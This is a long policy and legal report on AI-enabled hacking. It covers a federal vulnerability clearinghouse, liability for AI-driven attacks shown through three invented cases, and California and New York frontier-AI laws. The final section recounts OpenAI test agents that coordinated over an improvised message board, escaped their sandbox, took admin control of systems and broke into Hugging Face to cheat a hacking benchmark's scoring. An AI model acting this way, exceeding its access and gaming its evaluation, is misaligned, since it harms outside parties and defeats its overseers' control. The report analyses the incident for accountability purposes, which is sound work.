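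There is less public evidence about the last step. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that the security firm Mandiant had said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days. At that average, even a hospital that installed every patch immediately would be exposed for a week. Neither Mandiant's average nor Anthropic's count of patches covers the time operators take to install them, which attackers can use to study the patches.

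The government has published no results for Gold Eagle, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether it has speeded up any repairs. Officials said at the launch that it was already taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities, but they have not released the number of reports it has received, flaws it has confirmed or patches that operators have installed as a result.

### Legal protection for those who share

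A company that reports a flaw may create evidence against itself. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said that companies might be especially reluctant to report a flaw that has no fix yet (GovCIO Media & Research, *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

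The 2015 information-sharing law is meant to ease such fears. If a company meets the law's conditions, it gets:

- protection from liability for sharing information about cyber threats, and for monitoring networks and using defensive measures;
- an exemption that keeps what it shares with the government out of public-records requests;
- protection under antitrust law when it works with competitors on security;
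- assurance that sharing a document does not give up legal privilege, the right to keep communications with its lawyers confidential.

The law also limits how regulators can use the shared information against the company. But it protects the act of sharing, so it would not excuse a bank for ignoring a flaw in its own systems for a year.

It is unclear how well the law fits Gold Eagle. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that sending a report through a university-run platform counts as sharing it with the federal government. Independent researchers who find flaws worry that prosecutors could treat their probing as a computer crime. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. But the policy does not stop private lawsuits or state prosecutions, and a future administration could change it.

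The 2015 law also keeps expiring. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it through short extensions, with further lapses between them. When Gold Eagle opened, the law had eleven weeks left. A senior White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. Another extension keeps the law in force until 11 December 2026, and industry groups have asked Congress to renew it through 2035 (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

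The Trump administration wants a ten-year renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 8 December, three days before the law was due to expire, House lawmakers introduced a funding bill that would extend it only until 19 March 2027 (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). This uncertainty gives companies good reason to wait before building a permanent link to Gold Eagle.

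### Criticisms and the officials' replies

Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government didn't need to step in because the private sector was doing well. He would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given much of this role. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private efforts, and Bob Costello, a former CISA official, expects it to help small operators that can't investigate flaws themselves. The government can also contribute knowledge that companies lack, such as which industries foreign spies are targeting. This is a good reason for the government to be involved, but it doesn't explain why a new clearinghouse was needed instead of a larger CISA.

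Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports, supports the basic idea but doubts that Gold Eagle can do much to reduce duplicate scanning. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, which she wrote, points out that the clearinghouse can coordinate only its participants, and other researchers will keep scanning what they like. The same limit applies to checking reports. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks worries about false findings are a little outdated because experienced users of models like Mythos have become much better at weeding them out. Anthropic's figures support his view, with outside firms confirming 94% of the findings they reviewed. Most bad reports come from less careful people, who are also less likely to go through a federal clearinghouse before contacting a maintainer.

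Staffing is a more serious problem. Moussouris says the CERT Coordination Center lacks the money to hire the analysts it would need, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The Software Engineering Institute replies that automation and AI will analyse and rank reports before they reach the centre. This should help with sorting, but people still have to negotiate with software makers and settle disputes about a flaw's severity. The White House said it built Gold Eagle with existing resources, which does little to ease the concern about funding.

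A central store of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to attackers, because one break-in could give them what they would otherwise have to steal from many companies. Officials told The Record that they were building a way to distribute the information without leaks, but they have published few details. In November Treasury's financial crimes bureau took systems offline after a hack (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). No public report links that incident to Gold Eagle, but it shows why companies might want to see the safeguards before sharing flaws.

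Using a university institute may reassure some companies, because federal rules require such centres to be independent and free of conflicts of interest. But the Pentagon sponsors this one, and K&L Gates notes that these centres must disclose their affairs fully to their sponsor. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, also breaks into foreign systems, so companies may reasonably ask who can see reports of unrepaired flaws and for what purpose.

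Critics also question Treasury's leading role. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which helps explain the choice, but Moussouris says Treasury lacks the experience and relationships to coordinate repairs. Software makers and researchers have spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center. CISA responds that it helps run Gold Eagle. The specialists at CISA and Carnegie Mellon probably matter more to a volunteer maintainer than which department is nominally in charge.

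Finally, no central office can set the right order of repairs for everyone. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has called for "ruthless prioritization", but Moussouris argues that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's directive depend on the organisation applying them. A flaw in a file-sharing program might be urgent for a bank and trivial for a water utility that never connects the program to the internet. Gold Eagle can still warn both that criminals have started to exploit the flaw, which would be useful even if each operator decides for itself what to do next.

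### What coordination can do without power to order a repair

Coordination works best when people would act if they knew more. Suppose 200 companies use the volunteers' library in their products. A coordinator could warn them privately and agree on a release date, so that the hospital's supplier has an update ready when the volunteers publish their patch. It could also merge five reports of the same flaw into one and recommend temporary protection for a machine the hospital cannot update. None of this needs legal force, and a small operator would struggle to arrange it alone.

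A clearinghouse helps much less when people already know about a flaw but lack the time, money or motive to repair it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is human capacity to check flaws and to design and deploy patches. Better information can save some of that capacity, but a volunteer with 50 accurate, well-ranked reports still has 50 flaws to fix. If Gold Eagle brings in more findings without adding people to repair them, it could increase the backlog of unrepaired flaws.

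A legal deadline could push a profitable software company to make a known repair it has put off. It would achieve little with an unpaid volunteer, who could abandon the project, or a hospital that has nobody free to do the work. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress fund work by open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, and that it require, or at least strongly encourage, thorough checks of government and civilian networks.

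Even without new powers or money, officials could publish how many reports Gold Eagle receives, how long each stage takes and how many operators install the patches. Moussouris urged them at the start to record a baseline. With those figures, Congress could tell whether repairs are delayed because information is missing, a volunteer lacks time or a company has chosen not to act.

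## Responsibility, accountability and liability under present law

When people ask who was responsible for a computer break-in, they may want to know who caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, who has to explain it, who deserves blame or who has to pay. These can be different parties. Under present US law, the victim of an AI-enabled attack can often name several parties that contributed to it but still struggle to find one that has to pay.

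### Five meanings of responsibility

| Term | Meaning | How it can occur without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Contributing to the harm | A volunteer wrote the flawed code ten years ago and gave it away. She broke no rule and promised nobody anything. |
| Responsibility | Having a duty to prevent or repair the harm | A hospital's security chief has a duty to keep intruders out, even in a year when nobody tries to get in. |
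| Accountability | Having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences | A new chief executive has to explain to the board how the hospital handled an attack that ended before she arrived. |
| Blame | Deserving criticism for what one did, given what one knew and could do | A manager at an AI developer ignores a report of a trick that defeats the model's safeguards. By luck, no attacker ever uses it. |
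| Liability | Having a legal obligation to pay for the harm or suffer a penalty | A company has to pay when its driver carelessly injures someone on a delivery, although the company chose and trained the driver well. |

When many people each contribute a little to a harm, there may be nobody who knew and controlled enough to deserve all the blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The people involved may still deserve some blame, and each person's blame doesn't necessarily shrink as more people become involved. If two guards sleep through a burglary that either could have stopped, each has failed completely. Compensation is different because the victim's loss is a fixed sum, which courts in most states can divide according to each party's share of the fault.

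*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) examines this problem for AI agents that test computer defences by attacking them. With older tools, one could usually trace a harmful decision to the person running them. With an agent, the user sets the goal, one company trains the model and another may write the software that connects the model to its tools. It is also hard to predict what the agent will do, how far the effects will spread and who will use it. Older tools had one or another of these three problems, and precautions elsewhere could make up for it. Happe and colleagues argue that such precautions no longer suffice when all three occur together.

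### Three test cases

Three invented cases show how present law treats AI-enabled attacks.

In case A, a criminal opens an account with an American developer and uses a model hosted on computers the developer controls. He claims to be a security tester, and the model writes an exploit for a known flaw in a hospital's records software. A patch has been available for six weeks, but the hospital has put off installing it because that would take the records offline. The criminal locks the records and demands a ransom. The hospital cancels operations, and the delay seriously injures a patient.

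In case B, a wholesaler tells an AI agent to collect competitors' prices. The agent reaches the login page of a small supplier that has never dealt with the wholesaler, finds a flaw and copies a private price list. Nobody told the agent to break in. The agent changes nothing on the supplier's computers, but the supplier spends $40,000 finding out what happened. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports a similar incident on a smaller scale, in which an Australian wanted a place in an exercise class that was already full. His agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer to make room for him.

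In case C, an attacker downloads an open-weight model from a foreign company, retrains it to stop refusing harmful requests and runs it on rented computers. He uses it to wipe the systems of an American payroll company, and hundreds of small businesses cannot pay their staff for two weeks. Until recently an attacker would have needed a hosted frontier model for this, but Happe and colleagues cite research in which small models that people can run themselves achieved competitive results.

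### Computer-crime law and the need for intent

The federal computer-crime law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its text in the U.S. Code makes it a crime, among other things, to:

- intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it;
- knowingly send code or commands and thereby intentionally damage a computer;
- intentionally access a computer without authorisation and damage it as a result, with a heavier penalty if the damage was reckless.

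The attackers in cases A and C intended to break in and do damage, so both are guilty. The criminal who locked the hospital's records could face up to ten years in prison for a first offence of this kind because he disrupted medical care. If he recklessly caused the patient's serious injury, the maximum is 20 years. Using AI gives him no defence. In *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird expects courts to treat an agent that someone directs to hack as that person's tool.

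In Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, President Trump gave priority to prosecuting AI-enabled cybercrime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud. The section also covers people who use AI during a computer break-in to further another crime. It creates no new offence and no heavier sentence, and a victim such as a hospital could not use it in court to demand a prosecution. It may lead prosecutors to spend more time on AI cases, but it doesn't help them arrest criminals in countries that won't extradite them.

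Prosecutors would have no obvious case against the developer in case A. Helping someone commit a crime is a crime only if the helper intends to assist it, and this developer either believed the customer was a security tester or did not notice the customer.

### Whether anyone committed a crime in case B

Lawyers disagree most about case B, where an agent broke in but no human intended it to. Serious debate began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

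In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argue that a company could be liable under the CFAA for recklessness if it disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. They rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which the court allowed a car owner's claim to go ahead after the carmaker's remote software update caused unintended damage.

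The personal blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* reads the statute more narrowly. Even the offences that cover careless damage require intentional access, so "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone." On this reading, the defendant must have intended the access. The model cannot be a defendant, because that would mean treating software as a person, and nobody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers.

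The narrower reading fits the text better. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the car. In both cases a human intended the access, and the dispute was about the damage. The wholesaler in case B did not intend any access to the supplier's private systems. The recklessness argument has another problem in that case, because the CFAA defines damage as impairing data or a system, or making it unavailable, and copying a price list probably does neither.

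Prosecutors might still get around the lack of direct intent by arguing wilful blindness, which Alston & Bird discuss. Under this doctrine, courts can treat a defendant who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if he had known it. The Supreme Court requires that the defendant believe the fact is probably true and take steps to avoid confirming it, so carelessness is not enough. A wholesaler would fit that description if its agent had broken into two other suppliers the month before and it then switched off the agent's activity logs, but not if a first incident took it by surprise. Even then, it is unclear whether wilful blindness, which stands in for knowledge, could satisfy the CFAA's requirement of intentional access.

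In a pending case, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browsing agent shopped in customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The trial court applied ordinary computer-access law even though an agent had accessed the accounts. It found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some claims and ordered Perplexity to stop, but the order is on hold during the appeal. The appeals court heard argument in June (Kerr, 2026, *AI Agents and the CFAA*). The case does not raise the same difficulty as the wholesaler's, because Perplexity wanted its agent to enter Amazon's site, while the wholesaler never wanted its agent to get past the supplier's login page.

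The uncertainty about intent also affects private lawsuits. Victims can sue under the CFAA if they meet one of several conditions, such as losing at least $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating a break-in counts as a loss. The supplier's $40,000 qualifies. But the supplier can sue only someone who violated the act, so it has to prove intentional access, as a prosecutor would. Congress also ruled out CFAA suits over negligent software design, so the payroll company in case C cannot use the act against whoever wrote the flawed program that let the attacker in.

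### Negligence, and harm done through someone else's crime

A victim who cannot prove intent may be able to sue for negligence under state law. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused her a kind of harm that courts compensate.

The injured patient in case A could sue the hospital, which clearly owes its patients a duty of care. A jury would have to decide whether a six-week delay was unreasonable, given the dangers of leaving the flaw open and of working without records during the update. The hospital might want to recover its own losses from the software maker, but their contract probably excludes the maker's liability.

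Suing the developer is harder because a criminal chose to attack, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime. In general, nobody has a duty to protect strangers from criminals, but certain relationships can create one, such as a hotel's with its guests. Courts may also hold a defendant liable if its own carelessness created an opening for a foreseeable crime, as when a builder leaves a client's front door unlocked overnight and a burglar walks in.

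The patient would argue that the developer failed to prevent the kind of misuse its safeguards are meant to stop, and that its published risk assessments show it foresaw attacks like this one. The developer would reply that it sells the same service to many honest programmers and that this customer lied to get around its precautions. The patient has the better argument on foreseeability. Causation would be harder for her to prove, because the flaw had been public for six weeks and the criminal might have found an exploit elsewhere or used a different model. The developer also holds most of the records that could settle the question.

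She would also have to show what a careful developer would have done. Lawyers have struggled with this for ordinary software because the standard of care is hard to define, according to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging, which makes negligence harder to prove. He still thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. By contrast, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas considers it premature to rely on existing tort law (the law of civil wrongs) while AI's norms are so new, according to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025).

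In case B, there is no criminal between the wholesaler and the break-in. The supplier could argue that the wholesaler gave its agent too much freedom or failed to monitor it. The supplier might also prove fault without knowing how the model works. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could infer fault from a self-driving car running a red light, without examining the car's data. A court may be able to draw a similar inference when an agent gets past a stranger's login page.

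If the supplier sued in California, the wholesaler could not defend itself by arguing that the AI had acted on its own. A state law, AB 316, has barred that argument since 1 January 2026 for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI (Srinivasan, 2026). The law doesn't create a new claim, so the supplier would still have to prove that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused a harm for which it can recover.

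### Losses that are only financial

Under the economic loss rule, which applies in many states, someone who loses only money, without injury or property damage, usually cannot recover it through a negligence suit unless a special relationship connects the two sides. Judges adopted the rule partly because financial harm can spread without limit. If a careless driver blocks a bridge, for example, thousands of shops beyond it may lose a day's trade, and no driver could pay them all. The exceptions vary by state.

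This rule matters a great deal for cyberattacks, which often cost victims money without injuring anyone. The patient in case A suffered a physical injury, so the rule doesn't bar her claim. The supplier in case B spent $40,000 on investigators, which a court may well regard as a purely financial loss. In case C, the payroll company could argue that its wiped data was property, but courts have disagreed on whether data counts as property. Its customers lost only the use of a service, and they have no contract with anyone except the payroll company.

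The CFAA covers the cost of investigating a break-in but requires someone to have intended the access. Negligence law requires only carelessness but may not cover that cost. A company that carelessly lets its agent break into a stranger's computers, such as the supplier's, can therefore owe nothing under either body of law.

### Product liability

Product liability lets people sue over a product that had a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings when it left its maker. Courts developed it for physical goods, and they have not settled when software or an online service counts as a product. Axios reports that a European directive taking effect in December 2026 will make it easier to win compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

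Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that existing product-liability and consumer-protection law can address much of the problem while governments debate new rules. OpenAI already faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm. A hospital claim would be quite different. In case A, the model wrote what its user asked for, so the patient would have to argue that the design was defective because a lie was enough to get past the safeguards. In many states, she would also need to describe a safer design that the developer could practically have used.

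A failure-to-warn claim suits case B better. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes how a plaintiff might argue that an AI vendor failed to warn its customers about the foreseeable risks of letting an agent work alone, including unauthorised entry to other people's systems. The wholesaler could make this argument to pass some of the cost back to the developer. A clear warning would strengthen the developer's position, although a warning in the small print would not help the supplier, who never saw it.

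Product liability is least useful in case C. It mainly covers businesses that sell products, and the foreign company gave its model away. The attacker then deliberately removed the safeguards, and the company could argue that it isn't to blame for that modification.

### Paying without having been careless

For some activities, the law makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from nearby dynamite blasting. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) explains that the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities applies only if the activity is unusual, the harm is foreseeable, and the risk of harm is high even when people take reasonable care.

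Axios reports Calo's view that courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. The wholesaler's price-checking agent would not qualify for strict liability anyway, because collecting prices is neither unusual nor especially dangerous. The case for strict liability is stronger against a developer that turns off a frontier model's cyber safeguards and tells it to attack targets in a test. Few organisations do this, and the incidents of 2026 are evidence that the isolation around such tests can fail. No American court has ruled on the point.

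Employers are also liable, even without being at fault, when an employee wrongs someone in the course of the job. *Insuring emerging risks* suggests that courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents acting for their designers or users. That would help the supplier in case B, who would no longer have to prove that the wholesaler was careless. But the rule requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong, so a court would first have to decide whether software can commit one. If the loss was purely financial, the economic loss rule could still bar the supplier's claim.

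### What California and New York require

Two states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Both apply to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve most duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect unreleased model weights and involve outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models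 they use internally. In Executive Order 14409, Trump invites developers to provide early access before a planned release, so the states go further on internal use.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
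| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Protection for employees who raise concerns | Yes | No |
| Can a victim sue under it? | No; only the attorney general can seek penalties | No |

The New York deadline may also start earlier than California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that under the December agreement a company would have to report once it reasonably believed an incident had happened, while California's deadline would start only once an incident had definitely happened.

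Neither law makes it illegal to release a dangerous model or to be careless with one. Legislators in California and New York wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they put those words among the findings and statements of intent, not the enforceable duties. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework may be in full compliance. In California, developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers.

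The definitions of catastrophe exclude most cyberattacks. A risk counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. California's law also counts a cyberattack only if a model conducts it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The hospital's attacker chose his target and directed the work, so his attack would probably have fallen outside this part of the definition even if it had caused $2 billion in damage. The agent in case B acted without supervision, but it caused only $40,000 in costs.

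KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July break-in. That may be right, because the law counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical incident only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the other kinds of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED also reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only a model that deceives its own developer to escape control or monitoring, in an evaluation the developer designed to bring out that behaviour, and a hacking test isn't obviously such an evaluation.

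SB 53 might formally cover the foreign developer in case C, because California's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for copying, which covers publishing the weights. But if the company trained the model with less than 10^26 operations, it has no duties under SB 53, regardless of the model's hacking ability. A state attorney general would also find it hard to collect a penalty from a company with no American staff or property.

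These laws create some accountability. California developers must submit reports to a state office, and the attorney general can penalise them for breaking their published promises. But incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so a victim may never see one. SB 53 leaves other legal claims intact, and lawyers could cite a developer's published framework in a negligence suit as evidence of the dangers the developer foresaw and the precautions it considered reasonable. In December 2025, President Trump ordered steps, including possible lawsuits, against state AI laws he considers too burdensome, so the future of these laws is uncertain.

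### Victims with nobody to sue and no regulator

The injured patient in case A has the clearest route to compensation, because she can identify the hospital, it owed her care and her injury is physical. The hospital would find it harder to recover its own losses, because its attacker may be unknown or abroad, its contract probably protects the software maker, and its claim against the developer has to overcome the criminal's intervention and the economic loss rule. The Department of Health and Human Services can investigate how the hospital protected patient records and fine the hospital. No federal agency has a comparable power to set standards for the developer's safeguards, so the government can penalise the hospital more easily than the developer whose model wrote the exploit.

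The supplier in case B may not even learn that it has a claim. When Anthropic found in July that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, two of the three had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues. If the supplier does find out, it can try suing the wholesaler or the developer, but there is no federal regulator for stray agents that it could complain to. A judgment might also be worth little, because a small wholesaler running a powerful agent could easily be "judgment-proof", meaning that it lacks the assets to pay what it might owe. Such firms, which Trout (2025) discusses in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, have less reason to be careful because they cannot lose more than they have.

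In case C, the attacker and the developer are both hard to take to court. The payroll company could sue the American business that rented out the computers, but would have to show that the business ignored signs of a crime. The small businesses could sue the payroll company for breach of contract unless the contract excludes such claims, in which case they probably have nobody to sue. CISA could advise the payroll company but could not make anyone pay.

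Legal scholars disagree about how serious these gaps are. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct, and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. Clarkson's confidence in existing law is more convincing for people injured by a chatbot than for a supplier whose only loss is an investigator's bill. Courts have had little chance to settle the matter. Alston & Bird wrote in July that it knew of no criminal case under the CFAA over an agent's autonomous hacking, and California's civil suit against OpenAI, filed in November, is still at an early stage.

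## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test broke into Hugging Face to get a better result on the test. OpenAI did not connect the test with the break-in until a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have all published accounts of the incident, so the public knows more about it than about most break-ins.

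### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to decide what safeguards it needs. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that it switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in sandboxes, which are computing environments cut off from a company's other systems and the open internet.

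Two models powered the agents. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and the company never intended to release it. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, with safeguards, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

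OpenAI had a good reason to remove the filters, since a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to. That reason does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor that alerted staff without blocking the agents need not have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI concluded afterwards that the guardrails in its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe.

### Ten weeks of warnings

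OpenAI's investigators found signs of trouble going back to early May.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | One tried and failed to get around its internet restrictions; others began leaving each other notes on an internal software service | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
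| 26–27 June | Some took administrator control of the internal service | Security staff traced an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Their heavy use crashed the service | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the service down, restricted access and restarted cyber tests |
| 8–10 July | They reached the internet again and found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed | OpenAI did not notice |
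| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19 July | Some took over part of OpenAI's research computers | An alert prompted OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | | OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the break-in came in early July. By then, its staff knew that agents had taken control of the service that supplied them with software packages. The staff blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the service's software. A day after the tests restarted, agents got out through a different flaw in the same product.

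OpenAI closed the security hole it knew about, but the June takeover had also relied on a previously unknown flaw, so staff already had evidence that these agents could find new ones. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Part of the problem was poor communication within the company. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had come across it in June. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant.

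### What the agents reached

An agent here is one running copy of a model with its own task and tools, so a single model can power hundreds of agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, another research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack.

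According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live server instances and gained administrator-level access to parts of its computing system. They took login details for other internal services and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read five customer datasets, which appeared related to AI benchmarks (Dubach, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). On the way, they used an account at a company OpenAI does not name and broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

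The break-in could have done much more damage, because many organisations download software and models from Hugging Face and a tampered file might have spread to all of them. The agents altered one private code repository and proposed a change to it, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in anything it shipped. OpenAI says its customers' data and services were unaffected. The known harm is the loss of private data, the work of investigating and rebuilding, and the precautions Hugging Face asked its users to take, such as replacing their access tokens.

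The agents broke into Hugging Face to raise their score on the test, which helps explain why they did so little damage with so much access. According to early accounts, including one in Fortune (2026), they were looking for the test's answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, then spent days working on ways to get the scoring system to accept it. Agents with the same access but a different goal could have deleted data or shut systems down.

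### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its AI-assisted monitoring. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, then a customer, contacted the company the next day to ask whether its own data was affected.

The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own research computers, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the logins after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found traces of the same outside account and of an OpenAI server.

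California's lawyers write that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, however, the company's own alert started the investigation. Hugging Face's information clearly helped to complete it. In both accounts, Hugging Face spent days dealing with an attacker it could not identify while OpenAI had the evidence on its own computers.

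OpenAI stopped ExploitGym soon after the discovery. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the experimental model.

### The limits of the outside investigation

METR's investigation gives the public only a narrow check on OpenAI's account. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They studied the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had defined, which excluded the warnings in May and June and the slow response afterwards. OpenAI could also redact the report, although Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

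METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents, in which independent researchers would examine whether agents deceived people, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The investigators would need extensive access, which for now depends on the developer's consent.

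### Why the case is hard

If an OpenAI employee had ordered the attack, prosecutors would have had a straightforward case. Nobody did, so Hugging Face faces the same two obstacles as the supplier in case B: computer-crime law requires intentional access, and negligence law may not cover purely financial losses. OpenAI also never meant to release the experimental model, so the early-access process in Executive Order 14409 would not have brought in federal testers.

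OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the tester. This makes the case easier in one respect, because OpenAI can't blame a careless customer. But it also removed a source of warning. When a customer runs an agent, either the customer or the developer may notice a problem. Here, only OpenAI could see what the agents were doing until they reached other people's systems.

Vulnerabilities in JFrog's product and Hugging Face's systems made the attack easier, as did login details that some users had left where anyone could find them. JFrog, Hugging Face and these users helped cause the harm, but none of them knew about the test. OpenAI chose the model, its tools, its network access and its monitoring, and it alone could have stopped the agents before they left the sandbox.

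### California's lawsuit

State officials acted before any federal agency did. Fifteen states jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which wrongly describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had released. Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). So did Delaware, whose Department of Justice had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

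On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the break-in. It appears to be the first such suit by a US state, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

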